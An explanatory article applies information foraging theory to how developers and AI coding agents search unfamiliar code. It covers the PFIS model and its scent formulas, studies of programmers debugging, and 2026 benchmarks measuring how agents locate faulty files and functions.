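# Information foraging theory and how AI agents search unfamiliar code

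## What is information foraging theory, and how does a coding agent search?

Information foraging theory explains how people look for information, using a model of how animals look for food. A person with a question uses visible signs to judge which place is most likely to hold the answer, searches there, and moves on when another place seems more promising. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed the theory in the 1990s at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and software researchers later used it to explain how programmers find their way through code. Language models now do much of this searching too. A coding agent is a language model that works on a repository, the files that make up a software project. It works in a loop, calling a tool such as text search, receiving the result and choosing its next step.

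### From food to information

Optimal foraging theory, which biologists and anthropologists use to study how animals and human hunters feed, holds that evolution favours animals that gain more energy for the energy they spend. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied this idea to people who spend mostly time to gain valuable information. Searching a database resembles a wolf hunting its prey, while filtering incoming news resembles a spider building a web and waiting. Pirolli and Card had also watched professional market analysts share finds so that nobody missed important material, much as human hunters band together when food is uncertain.

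They did not claim that people search perfectly. An optimality model describes the best strategy a situation allows, but people with limited time and partial knowledge usually settle for one that is good enough. They also treated a document's value as dependent on the task, so a source file that is decisive for one bug can be worthless for the next. *Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), a review for Canada's defence research agency, repeats an example of Pirolli's in which the value can be measured in money. A shopper about to pay X for a product visits a comparison site and finds an equivalent one for Y. The visit was worth X minus Y, less the cost of the visit. Most searches, including searches for bugs, can't be valued this way, and Bryant counts this among the main difficulties in applying the theory.

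*Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) compared a computer model's predictions with the recorded steps of people browsing. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) set out the theory as three kinds of model: one for dividing time among places, one for judging value from visible signs, and one for choosing which kinds of information to pursue.

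### The constructs, in code

Suppose an online shop's checkout rejects discount codes typed in lower case, and the bug report goes to a developer who has never seen the shop's repository. In *How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (2013), Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues adapted the theory's vocabulary to situations like this.

The developer is the predator, and the prey is what the developer needs to know to make the fix. In practice, Lawrance and colleagues equate the prey with the places in the code that must change. In the shop, that place is `clean_code`, a short function in `text_utils.py` that strips stray spaces from a customer's input but leaves lower-case letters as they are. Anything the developer has to learn on the way, such as how the shop stores its codes, is also prey.

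A patch is a place where information clusters, such as a function, class or file. Patches can contain smaller patches, as a folder contains files and a file contains functions. Henley (2021), in *A theory of how developers seek information*, also counts program output and stack traces (lists of the function calls under way when a program failed) as patches.

The topology is the network of paths that connect the patches. In the Eclipse editor, a developer can click on a function's name where the code calls it and go to its definition. That path is a link, and following it takes one click. The same code has a different topology in an editor without that feature.

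Cues are the visible signs of what a link leads to. Lawrance and colleagues give the example of the Java line `System.out.println(someData);`, where `println` is the link and the words in the line are the cues. In the shop, the file name `discounts.py` is a strong cue because the bug report is about discounts. The name `text_utils.py` shares no words with the bug report.

Information scent is the searcher's estimate, based on the cues on the screen, of how likely a path is to lead to the prey. Two developers can get different scents from the same list of files. One who has seen this sort of letter-case bug before might go straight to `text_utils.py`.

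Diet is the range of information types that a searcher bothers with. Our developer might read source files and tests but skip the shop's French and German translation files. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which someone with better things to read should ignore however much of it arrives. By the same logic, forty search hits in translation files give the developer no more reason to open one than a single hit would.

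Finally, enrichment means changing the environment to make the search more productive. Bookmarking a function and running a text search are both examples. Henley points out that a text search creates a new patch, the list of results.

### The choice rule

At any moment, in Henley's account, the searcher has three options: keep reading in the current patch, follow a link to another, or enrich the environment. The theory's central rule is that the searcher takes the option with the highest expected value per expected cost:

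$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \frac{E(v_i)}{E(c_i)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of option $i$, $c_i$ is its cost, and $E$ marks an expectation. In this example, finding the prey is worth 1 and cost is measured in minutes. The developer gives `discounts.py` a 60 percent chance of holding the prey and expects to spend two minutes reading it, so its expected value is 0.30 per minute. The much longer `checkout.py` has an estimated 80 percent chance but would take ten minutes, which gives 0.08 per minute. `text_utils.py` has a 5 percent chance and would take one minute, which gives 0.05. The developer opens `discounts.py` because it has the highest expected value per minute.

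The prey is not there. The developer does find a call to `clean_code` there, though, and that call is a cue that sharply raises the estimate for `text_utils.py`. Every number in the calculation was a guess made before looking. Bryant draws the parallel with an animal that cannot know what a piece of food will yield until it has eaten it, and so must judge by the type. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, separate the searcher's estimates from the actual values and costs, and blame the gap between them for most inefficient searches. It follows that a file with nothing useful in it may still have been the right file to open. Only the cues available beforehand can settle that. (A companion rule, the marginal value theorem, covers when to leave a patch.)

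### One bug, one loop

A coding agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a scaffold, the ordinary program around it that carries out the actions specified in that text. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that every agent that leaves decisions to the model has tools to read, search, edit and run code. The clearest exception was Aider, where the user picks the files and the model only writes the edits.

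When a typical agent receives the shop's bug, its scaffold assembles the context before the model does anything. The context is the text the model has available when it chooses a step. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, this includes general instructions, descriptions of the tools, the permissions, the current folder, and finally the user's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) likewise describes the user's prompt as only a small part of what the model receives.

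The model first requests a search of the repository for the word "discount". The scaffold runs the search, typically with `grep`, a standard program that prints every line containing a given word, and adds the hits to the context. They come from `discounts.py`, from a file that draws a promotional banner, from a test file and from the translation files. Next the model requests `discounts.py`, and the scaffold adds its text to the context. The file contains a function that passes the customer's input through `clean_code` and looks up the result in a table of upper-case codes. The model searches for `clean_code` and finds it in `text_utils.py`. It reads the function and requests an edit that converts the input to capitals. Then it runs the tests. If one fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the context and the loop continues. If they all pass, the model writes a closing message to the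 user and the loop ends.

*JET* (2026), which concerns agents that answer questions about repositories, represents step $i$ as the model's output $y_i$ and the observation $o_i$ that comes back. The output can be reasoning, a tool call or both. The scaffold appends the observation to the context before the next step, so when the model edits `text_utils.py`, its input includes the banner file's search hits and everything else that came back earlier.

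The trajectory is the ordered record of all this. In Codex, as Bolin shows, each tool call appears with its exact command and an identifier, and the tool's output carries the same identifier, so a reader can match them. An overseer can see which words the agent searched for, which files it opened and in what order, what text came back, and what it edited and ran. The reasoning is harder to inspect because Codex keeps it as a short readable summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The trajectory also doesn't list the files that the model might have opened instead, although some appear in the search results.

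On a short task, the trajectory and the context hold nearly the same text. On a long task they differ, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the context gets too long, the scaffold replaces the earlier history with a shorter version, which is called compaction. After compaction, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, continues from a summary and the five files it accessed most recently, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. A file the agent read in the first hour can therefore be in a full log of the run but no longer in the context. An agent can also hand a search to a sub-agent, a second run of a model with a fresh context. The sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of one or two thousand. The lead agent's record then contains the findings but not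 the search that produced them, unless someone also saves the sub-agent's trajectory.

### How well the theory fits the loop

| Construct | In the agent's loop | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | The model, acting through its scaffold | Natural |
| Prey | The code that must change, here `clean_code` | Natural |
| Patch | A file, a function, a list of search hits | Natural |
| Cue | A file name, an identifier, a search hit | Natural |
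| Scent | Whatever makes the model favour one tool call over another | Loose: visible only through its effects |
| Topology | What the agent can reach with one tool call | Loose: almost any file whose path it has |
| Diet | The kinds of file it opens or passes over | Fairly natural |
| Enrichment | Searching, listing a folder, writing notes | Natural |
| Cost | Tokens, money and room in the context | Loose: reading keeps costing later |

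Of the theory's concepts, cues apply best to coding agents. Anthropic's engineers observe that the name `test_utils.py` implies a different purpose in a folder of tests than in a folder of core logic. They also note that folder structure, naming and timestamps help both agents and people.

Scent is harder to measure, because the measure can't depend on the agent's choices. If the only evidence that a path had the strongest scent is that the agent took it, then "agents follow the strongest scent" is true by definition and explains nothing. Lawrance and colleagues faced the same problem when studying people, and used the overlap of words between the bug report and the code as a proxy for scent.

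An agent also can't skim a file as a developer can. A developer who opens a long file can glance down it, see that it's irrelevant and close it within seconds. When a tool returns text to an agent, that text stays in the context until compaction removes it. Anthropic's guide treats attention as a budget that every added token reduces, so a useless file keeps using up attention after the agent has read it. An agent can request only the first lines of a file, and *FastCode* (2026) provides search tools that return file paths, match counts and function signatures (their names and inputs) without the code inside the functions. These are about the closest an agent comes to skimming, but it still has to decide what to request before seeing any of it.

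The theory suits a searcher who relies on cues in unfamiliar code, but models have read a great deal of public code in training and may remember it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models pieces of bug reports from well-known open-source projects, with no access to the files. The models could often name the affected files or functions, and sometimes recalled the fix itself. In *GraphScent*, Naagarajan (2026) asked models to name the faulty files from the project's name and the bug report alone. They sometimes could, and when the report did not reveal the file name, they did better on widely studied projects than on less familiar ones. An agent that opens the right file at once may be following a cue or remembering, and the trajectory looks the same either way. Experienced developers also remember code, but seldom from a project that is new to them.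 The best tests of foraging therefore use code the model cannot have seen in training, or disguise familiar code, as Chen and colleagues did by renaming files and functions before the agents searched.

The theory's explanation of why people search well does not apply to language models. Bryant reports Pirolli's argument that people reuse mental machinery that evolved for finding food, whereas any search skill a language model has came from training. Some builders program the theory into their agents. *PatchScout* (2026) describes an agent that collects web pages on a theme, scores each link by the chance that it leads to a relevant page, and has an explicit policy for switching patches. Bolin's account of the Codex loop describes no such scoring or policy. The model simply produces the next tool call, so calling its search foraging is a hypothesis about its behaviour.

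Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that foraging is becoming the wrong description even for people, who increasingly produce the information they want by prompting a model and refining its output. That may well describe the shop's owner, who types a complaint and waits for a fix, but the agent that receives the complaint still has to go from file to file. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour hold that the theory needs a new test in each new kind of information environment, so it takes new evidence to show whether the agent searches as the theory predicts. They cite a case where the theory failed, in research that found no scent-following among people using screen readers (software that reads a page aloud). Like a coding agent, these users could not glance over the information in front of them.

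## How do developers search code they do not know?

Researchers tested information foraging theory on human developers before coding agents existed. Developers spend much of their time on a programming task looking for things. In an experiment by Ko and colleagues, student developers working on a program of nine source files spent 35 percent of their time navigating it. Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets*, analysed how nine professional developers debugged and put the figure at 50 percent. Srinivasa Ragavan, Pandya and colleagues (2017), in *PFIS-V*, attribute the gap to different definitions, since the 35 percent covers only the mechanics of getting from place to place, while the 50 percent includes other parts of information seeking.

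Older theories of debugging largely leave this movement out. In 1983, Brooks argued that a programmer starts with a broad hypothesis about how the program works, splits it into narrower ones, and checks the narrowest against particular lines of code. Brooks worked with short programs on paper, which a reader could hope to understand completely, but nobody reads 80,000 lines that way. Lawrance and colleagues proposed that in a large program, the cues on the screen and the links between places are enough to predict where a developer goes next, whatever the developer's hypotheses. If they were right, the proposal had practical value, because a programming tool can process the words on the screen but can't observe a hypothesis.

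### Ten programmers and a news reader

The participants were 12 professional programmers from IBM, each with at least two years of Java experience. One served as a pilot and one recording failed, which left ten. None of the participants knew the program, RSSOwl, an open-source news feed reader with 193 class files (a class is Java's basic unit of code) and 80,520 lines.

Each participant spent up to an hour on each of two reports from RSSOwl's bug tracker. One described a bug that made headlines show the codes web pages use for special characters instead of the characters themselves. The other requested a missing feature that would remove news items once they reached a certain age. The researchers chose problems too hard to finish in an hour because they were more interested in how participants navigated the code than in their repairs. Both reports were still open, so participants couldn't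 look up the answers online.

The participants worked alone and thought aloud, and anyone who went quiet got an instant message asking them to keep talking. The researchers classified a remark as a hypothesis if it was explicitly about where the bug was or how to fix it, and as scent if it was about what to look for, or about picking up or losing a trail. One participant's work on the headline bug shows how the two could alternate. On spotting a method called `getTitle`, the participant said "GetTitle, there we go!", which counted as gaining scent. The participant then said "so this is the problem", a revised hypothesis, and mentioned a new thing to look for, a way to test whether a title contains HTML.

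Every participant made more remarks about scent than about hypotheses on both bugs, by an average ratio of 4.14 to 1. Some participants proposed only one or two original hypotheses per bug, though they revised them often. They later abandoned half of the hypotheses they started. Participants made frequent finds, often by accident. A participant would look for one thing, find something more interesting and change direction. One participant came across a class called an entity resolver while browsing, didn't know what it was, and stopped to find out. Source code on the screen prompted far more of these searches than the bug report, the running program or the web did.

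The fourfold ratio partly reflects the method. Lawrance and colleagues counted a remark about a promising direction as scent even if an unspoken hypothesis lay behind it. People may also find it easier to voice a thought about something on the screen than a theory about the bug. Lawrance and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which make the ratio uncertain. There is stronger evidence that scent-following is common. Eisenstadt had earlier collected 78 programmers' accounts of real debugging, of which 27 described gathering data with only a rough idea of what to look for and four described controlled experiments.

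### Six modes of debugging

To find out when in a session this happened, the researchers reviewed videos of four sessions by two participants and sorted nearly everything the participants did into six modes.

In *mapping*, a participant scans names and files to learn what the program contains. "Let me see what the project is made out of," one said. In *drill-down mapping*, the participant studies a few parts closely, for example by reading detailed comments to work out what happens when the program creates a certain object. *Observing the failure* means getting the program to misbehave, so the prey at this stage is the failure. One participant clicked through news items in RSSOwl without finding an example of what the report described. *Locating the fault* means searching for the code responsible or, for the missing feature, a place to attach new code. The participant then moves on to *fixing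 the fault* and *verifying* the fix.

Fixing took far longer than all the other modes combined in three of the four sessions. One participant wrote new code for about 15 minutes, decided the approach was wrong, deleted most of it and ran out of time on the second attempt. Participants followed scent in all six modes, whereas 76 of the 101 remarks about hypotheses came during fixing.

Of the six modes, mapping matters most to someone judging a search from outside. Both participants began with it on both tasks, even though they had already worked on the same program for up to an hour before the second. Lawrance and colleagues believe that developers need mapping before they can follow scent at all, because a name such as "entity resolver" is a poor cue to somebody who doesn't know what the program's parts are for. Mapping takes developers into files that are unlikely to contain the fault. Anyone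 who compared the files opened with the files changed would count that reading as waste, although it may have made the later cues intelligible. The six modes are based on only two participants, too few to tell how much mapping is normal.

### How PFIS turns words into a prediction

Lawrance and colleagues built a computer model called PFIS, for Programmer Flow by Information Scent, to test whether scent and links predict navigation. They had introduced it five years earlier, using the same sessions, in *Using Information Scent to Model the Dynamic Foraging Behavior of Programmers* (Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues, 2008). PFIS adapts a model of how people move through websites. Given a bug report, the source code and a starting place, it estimates how likely a developer is to visit each part of the program.

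It starts with the topology of one-click links, which connect a class to its methods (Java's functions) and a method to the methods it calls. Code is much more densely linked than the web because every identifier in Eclipse can lead to a definition or a use.

PFIS then collects the words at and around each link and splits compound names, so `getSafeXMLFeedURL` becomes *get*, *safe*, *xml*, *feed* and *url*. It reduces words to their stems, so that "decoded" matches "decode", and discards Java's reserved words and common English words such as "the".

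Each remaining word gets a weight, which is high if the word is frequent in one text and rare in the rest:

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{\text{freq}_{i,j}}{\max_v \text{freq}_{v,j}} \times \log\frac{N}{n_i}$$

The fraction is the number of times word $i$ occurs in text $j$, divided by the count for the most common word in that text. $N$ is the number of texts, and $n_i$ is the number of texts that contain word $i$.

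The scent of a link is the cosine similarity between the words around the link, $d$, and the words of the bug report, $q$:

$$\text{sim}(d,q) = \frac{\sum_i w_{i,d}\, w_{i,q}}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_{i,d}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_{i,q}^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two texts have the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common.

Suppose the headline report boils down to four words, *html*, *entity*, *title* and *decode*, and every word has a weight of 1. A developer is reading an invented method, `showItem`, which has links to three others:

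| Link | Words shared with the report | Calculation | Scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decodeTitle` | decode, title | 2 / (√2 × √4) | 0.71 |
| `getTitle` | title | 1 / (√2 × √4) | 0.35 |
| `openTab` | none | 0 / (√2 × √4) | 0 |

Realistic weights would narrow the gap. Many Java method names begin with "get", so the word's weight would be close to zero and `getTitle` would score about 0.5.

PFIS next rescales the scores so that the links out of each place add up to 1. In the equal-weight example, `decodeTitle` gets two thirds and `getTitle` one third, and the model treats these as the shares of developers who would follow each link. Finally it spreads the scores through the program in repeated rounds:

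$$A(t) = \alpha \, PS \, A(t-1) + E$$

$A(t)$ lists the score of every place after round $t$, $PS$ is the table of shares, $E$ marks the starting place, and $\alpha$ adjusts for developers who stop following links. The 2008 runs used 100 rounds, with $\alpha$ set to 1.

If the developer starts in `showItem`, that method has a score of 1. After one round of spreading, `decodeTitle` has 0.67 and `getTitle` has 0.33. If `decodeTitle` links only to a method called `entityTable`, and there are no other links, `entityTable` receives the full 0.67 in the next round, and after that nothing changes. Dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities: 0.375 for `showItem`, 0.25 each for `decodeTitle` and `entityTable`, and 0.125 for `getTitle`. PFIS therefore predicts more visits to `entityTable`, two clicks away, than to `getTitle`, one click away.

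Scent is a property of links, so the same destination can look more promising from one place than from another. In the online shop, the file name `text_utils.py` would score 0, but the call to `clean_code`, which leads to the same file, would score above 0 because it contains the word "code".

### Where the predictions worked

In the 2008 results, PFIS predicted developers' visits only weakly, but almost as well as the pooled visits of all the other participants did. On the headline bug, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the number of times a participant visited each class averaged 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The figure for the pooled visits was 0.33, and PFIS was significantly better than any one fellow participant was on average. Developers took such different routes that even the other participants' visits predicted theirs poorly. On the missing feature,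 the figures were lower still, at 0.17 for PFIS and 0.21 for the pooled visits.

PFIS did better on the moves that participants made more than once. RSSOwl's 193 classes allow 37,056 moves from one class to another, and the model selected 1,162 of them, about 3 percent. Those 1,162 included 42 of the 61 repeated moves on the headline bug, or 69 percent, and 33 of the 103 on the missing feature, or 32 percent.

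In the 2013 analysis, Lawrance and colleagues compared PFIS with plain text similarity, which matches the bug report against the full text of each possible destination and ignores links. On the headline bug, PFIS ranked the place where a participant went next about 22 positions higher on average. The top fifth of its ranking had a 90 percent chance of including that place. For 193 classes, that would be a list of about 39, which narrows the search considerably but falls far short of identifying the next file.

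On the missing feature, plain similarity did better than PFIS by about 15 positions. The theory has trouble explaining this, because plain similarity uses text that the developer may not have opened yet, while PFIS uses the cues a developer can see. Lawrance and colleagues could only speculate that bugs and feature requests differ in kind.

In the 2008 paper, one participant working on the headline bug had a concrete idea of the problem within about two minutes, and another within about five. On the missing feature, one took 23 minutes to get beyond restating the request, and another took 29 to ask when the new feature should run. The bug report listed symptoms and circumstances, while the feature request described what the program should do. The feature could reasonably be added in several places, so the prey had no single location. Of the 103 repeated moves on that task, neither scent nor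 links explained 47. Eleven of those 47 involved classes that participants had just added.

Participants also doubled back, but the original PFIS did not account for where they had already been. On the missing feature, 27 of the 54 moves that they made more than three times were returns to a class they had just left or cycles between two classes, compared with 6 of 32 on the headline bug. PFIS3, a later version, accounts for the developer's past navigation. Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues extended PFIS3 to programs that exist in several similar copies, where their model was up to 25 percent more accurate than PFIS3.

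PFIS also leaves out text search, which can show developers words from files they have not opened. Eleven of the 12 original participants used search, but few benefited much from Eclipse's search feature, which listed results alphabetically by class. This omission would matter more for a coding agent that starts with `grep`.

### What developers say they are looking for

PFIS uses the bug report to represent what a developer is looking for. Lawrance and colleagues found that the report predicted where participants went better than the participants' own remarks, recorded as they thought aloud for two hours. Whenever a participant voiced a hypothesis or named something to look for, the researchers ranked the possible destinations by similarity to that remark and again by similarity to the bug report. The participant's actual destination was about 50 positions higher on average in the bug report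 ranking, and the margin was almost the same for both kinds of remark.

One suggested reason is that people often leave their hypotheses unsaid. Another is that what they do say depends heavily on the situation. "Where is that?" makes sense to somebody who can see the screen, but it gives a word-matching formula nothing to match. The formula also can't distinguish "getTitle?" from "getTitle!", although a participant who said the first was still searching and one who said the second had found it.

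Both reasons have as much to do with the measuring instrument as with the speakers. A colleague watching the screen could have worked out what "that" was, and might well have predicted the developer's next move better than the bug report did. Still, the result shows that the text of a developer's stated aim, on its own, only weakly predicts where the developer goes next.

A clearer statement might not have stayed accurate for long anyway. The researchers tried to follow each scent in the videos from when a participant took it up until they found or lost it, but couldn't because participants switched to something else so often. In *Reactive Information Foraging*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2012) tested a system that recommends places in the code to programmers, and their results also suggested that goals change quickly and often. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals*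 (2010) had already introduced PFIS2, a version of the model that allows for such changes. PFIS2 predicted programmers' daily navigation well over seven months.

### How often a move pays off

PFIS predicts where developers go, but it doesn't measure whether going there was worth it. In information foraging theory, developers choose where to go based on expected value per expected cost. *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* (Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues, 2016) compared developers' predictions of value and cost with the actual results. More than half of the choices produced less value than the developer had predicted, and nearly 40 percent cost more than predicted.

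So developers misjudged value more often than they underestimated cost. The percentages alone don't establish that developers are too optimistic, because a developer whose guesses were too high as often as too low would still be disappointed about half the time. Choosing the most promising option adds to the disappointment, because anybody who picks the highest of several uncertain estimates will tend to pick an overestimate. If five files each have a 30 percent chance of holding the prey, and a developer's estimates for them range from 10 to 50 percent, the developer will open the file estimated at 50 percent, which is the one they overestimated most. The remedy is better cues.

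Developers spend 35 to 50 percent of their time navigating, and Piorkowski and colleagues asked whether that is too much or comes with the work. Disappointing moves account for some of that time, but some of these moves are unavoidable, as with `discounts.py` in the shop example.

### Fixing and learning

The value of information depends on the task, and a small change in the instructions can alter the search. In *To Fix or to Learn?*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2015) gave 11 computer science students the same bug report and the same code from jEdit, an open-source text editor with 98,652 lines of Java. The bug concerned deleting "folded" code, which the editor has collapsed out of view. The researchers told six students to fix the bug and the other five to learn enough about it to help a new team member fix it.

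The researchers were interested in production bias, the psychologist John Carroll's term for the tendency to treat learning as an obstacle to finishing the job. An earlier field study had found that professional developers avoid understanding existing code when they can. Both groups of students needed much the same information, and the learners were free to edit the code if that helped them.

Each student worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud. Afterwards the researchers played back the screen recording and asked about each point where the student had chosen between places to look. This gave them 81 decisions to analyse. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of information they sought. For instance, students in both groups searched for the text of the "delete lines" menu item.

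The learners and fixers differed in where they chose their next step. The learners tended to use the list of the project's packages and classes or search results, which Eclipse arranges by the same structure. Piorkowski and colleagues liken these views to a book's table of contents. The fixers tended to use stack traces, which work more like an index because each entry leads directly to a line of code. One fixer, who was in a hurry, wanted "as little of that really high level architectural stuff" as possible.

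Learners and fixers also followed different cues. The program's output, such as a menu label or an error, inspired about 45 percent of the cues that learners followed, compared with 28 percent for fixers. Several learners started by running jEdit and reproducing the bug, but only one fixer took cues from the running program. Fixers relied more on the content of code they had already seen, which inspired 21 percent of their cues, compared with 8 percent for learners.

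Few decisions in either group led to what the student was after. Piorkowski and colleagues counted successes separately for when students stuck with one kind of cue from one decision to the next and when they switched. Students said the search had met its goal in 11 of these 61 decisions. Learners did significantly better when they switched (four successes in nine decisions) than when they stuck with one kind of cue (one in 17), but all four successes came from the same two people. Fixers did better when they stuck with one kind of cue (five in 23) than when they switched (one in 12), but that difference could easily be chance.

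These studies give a rough human baseline for judging coding agents. Developers in unfamiliar code also open a lot that doesn't help them, so a file that an agent opens and never uses doesn't by itself show that the agent searches worse than a person would. The task wording also has to match, because an agent told to fix a bug and a developer told to understand it would probably read different things even if they were equally good at searching. The samples are too small to estimate how much unhelpful reading is normal: ten professionals on two bugs, nine in the study of diets and 11 students on one bug. The participants in the RSSOwl and jEdit studies also worked in Java and in Eclipse, where looking at a file takes a click and a glance. Researchers who study agents usually measure unused reading by comparing what an agent opened with what the task needed, whereas the jEdit study relied on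 whether the students said they had found what they wanted.

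## What leads an agent to one file and away from another?

If information scent guides coding agents as it guides developers, three predictions follow. Agents should go to files whose names and contents share words with the task. A strong match in the wrong place should draw them there. When cues are too weak for any path to stand out, agents should search more widely before they settle on a file. Experiments from 2026 partly support all three predictions. They also suggest that agents have a memory of the project's code, which a developer new to the project lacks.

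### Words that match the task

File paths are among the first cues an agent sees, and *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) measures how much one model, Qwen2.5-14B, depends on them. For each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which come from well-known Python projects, the model chose among 100 files picked by BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. It located the fault in 62.3 percent of tasks with the original paths, an average of 42.0 percent with aliases in their place, and 46.7 percent with swapped paths. Paths are therefore strong cues, at least for a model choosing from a list, but the original paths may also have helped because the model had memorized them in training.

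Word matching is only part of scent, however. Naagarajan showed three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model a bug report and a condensed view of one piece of code, and asked for a relevance score from 0 to 3. The study used 211 reports from 86 Python repositories. It compared the scores for code near the fault with the scores for decoys, which shared many words with the report but lay far from the fault:

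$$\text{Scent}(r) = P(S_r > S_{\text{decoy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_r = S_{\text{decoy}})$$

$S_r$ is the score of a piece of code with relation $r$ to the fault, such as calling the faulty function. A scent of 0.5 means the model can't tell such code from a decoy. Functions that call the faulty code had a scent of 0.60 to 0.64, depending on the model's size. The class or other unit that encloses the faulty code had a scent of 0.64 to 0.72. Functions that the faulty code calls had a scent of only 0.48 to 0.49, so reading them gave the model no useful direction.

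The callers outscored the decoys even though the decoys' wording was about twice as similar to the report. Naagarajan suggests that a caller often handles the feature where the user noticed the problem and passes the work to the faulty function. A helper function looks fine when read on its own. This fits the online shop, where the code in `discounts.py` leads to the faulty `clean_code`. If the fault had been in `discounts.py`, an agent that read `clean_code` first would have learned little about where to look next.

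The decoy results are also relevant to the second prediction. On four popular projects, the smallest Gemma model gave the top score to 50.9 percent of the decoys, and the largest to 9.6 percent. So larger models in this family are much less likely to be misled by shared words.

### Matches that mislead

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that compares the code that agents read with the code that experts judged sufficient, examines several failures closely. Two of them involve agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and working on Django, a Python framework for building websites.

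In the task django-11138, Django ignored the time zone setting of individual databases. The agent, OpenHands, used `grep` to look for a database function that appears only in Django's MySQL code, so all the hits came from there. The equivalent code for two other database systems, in `sqlite3/` and `oracle/`, also needed attention. Both folders had appeared in the agent's earlier listings, but it never followed up on them.

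The theory explains the failure well up to this point. The search created a new patch, the list of hits, in which only MySQL code could appear. Two folder names in a long listing were faint cues by comparison. But the agent then had trouble running MySQL, so it reproduced the bug in SQLite instead. That should have sharply raised the scent of `sqlite3/`, yet the agent repaired only the MySQL code. A misleading match can't explain why the agent didn't act on strong evidence for another path.

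The second task, django-11630, concerned an error that Django raises when models (the classes that describe stored data) use the same database table. The report's wording, such as "models" and `db_table`, suggested the code that defines models. Agentless, which follows fixed stages rather than an open-ended loop, first chose ten files, five of them from `django/db/models/`. It left out `django/core/checks/model_checks.py`, which produces the error. The later stages could only work with the files already chosen, and Agentless changed how Django computes table names. The correct fix changes the check to give a warning when a project uses database routers, which direct data to different databases.

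As in the shop example, the report described the symptom accurately, but the code to change was elsewhere. The shop's agent recovered because it read `discounts.py` and followed the call to `clean_code`. Agentless could not recover this way. It also missed a better cue, the error code E028. Words like "model" occur all over Django, but an error code should occur in very few places, so a text search for E028 would probably have led straight to the right file. PFIS, the scent model that researchers built for developers, gives rare words more weight for this reason.

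Two hand-picked failures can't show how often this happens. In a larger experiment, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026, *SHERLOC*) gave coding agents a written lead before they started, naming a location, a suspected cause and a possible fix. GPT-5.2, which could see the correct fix, graded the leads from 1 to 5. For OpenHands running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, leads graded 4 or higher raised the share of tasks solved from 74.8 to 80.4 percent. On the tasks with poorer leads, the share fell from 38.5 to 31.3 percent.

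Tamoyan and colleagues also gave agents a lead from a different, randomly chosen bug, and the success rate stayed close to normal. Agents apparently disregard a lead that is unrelated to the task, but a wrong lead that fits the task lowers their success rate considerably. These wrong leads may have given the wrong cause as well as the wrong place, so the whole drop can't be attributed to misdirected search.

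### The right file, the wrong function

An agent can also follow good scent to the right file and then choose the wrong function. *RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on LocBench, which has 560 Python tasks in which the agent has to name the files and functions that need changing. The models included Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, all run in mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source scaffold. When the agents gave a wrong answer about functions, they still chose one in the correct file 44 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the model and the search tools.

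Chai and colleagues call the cause premature anchoring, meaning that the agent settles on a prominent function, often one that handles incoming requests, before looking at its neighbours. Ordinary code search encourages this because it returns a flat list of snippets that show little of what else each file contains. In one case from GitPython, a library for working with Git repositories, the search returned mostly helper functions and the agent missed the target, `Git.execute`.

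RepoNav keeps the same search engine but groups the hits by file. Under each file it lists the functions that match the query, a few that don't, and a short list of candidates to inspect. The agent can also call up an outline of the whole file. Chai and colleagues compared this with three simpler set-ups:

| What the agent could use | All files correct | All functions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands only | 73.3% | 44.1% |
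| Shell and snippet search | 75.3% | 48.4% |
| The same, plus file outlines | 75.5% | 50.9% |
| RepoNav | 77.4% | 55.7% |

The figures are averages over the seven models, and an answer counts as correct if the agent's top five guesses include everything that needed changing. RepoNav made little difference to finding files but more to finding functions, which suggests that agents often choose the wrong function because they haven't seen the alternatives. In another test, with GPT-OSS-120B, putting more of each file's structure directly into the search results worked less well than RepoNav's compact version (47.0 percent against 52.1) and used more tokens. RepoNav also prints hints that encourage the agent to compare functions before committing, so some of its benefit may come from instructions rather than better cues. With GPT-OSS-120B, RepoNav used about twice as many tokens as snippet search.

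### Files that agents never reach

LocBench tests whether an agent can find where to make a change, but an agent may also need files it won't edit. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) define a needed file as one the agent should read next. They built tasks from real development records and gave the agent the repository as it stood before the change. In one type of task, the agent receives a description of a code change and must find the related tests. In another, it receives a reviewer's comment and must find the other files the comment affects. In a third, it receives the output of a failed test and must find the source file responsible.

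Qin and Xie logged three agents on 287 such tasks. An agent running GPT-5.4-mini never touched a needed file in 35.2 percent of the tasks. Codex never touched one in 27.2 percent with GPT-5.4 and 29.3 percent with GPT-5.5. When Codex did reach a needed file, the first one was, at the median, the third file it touched.

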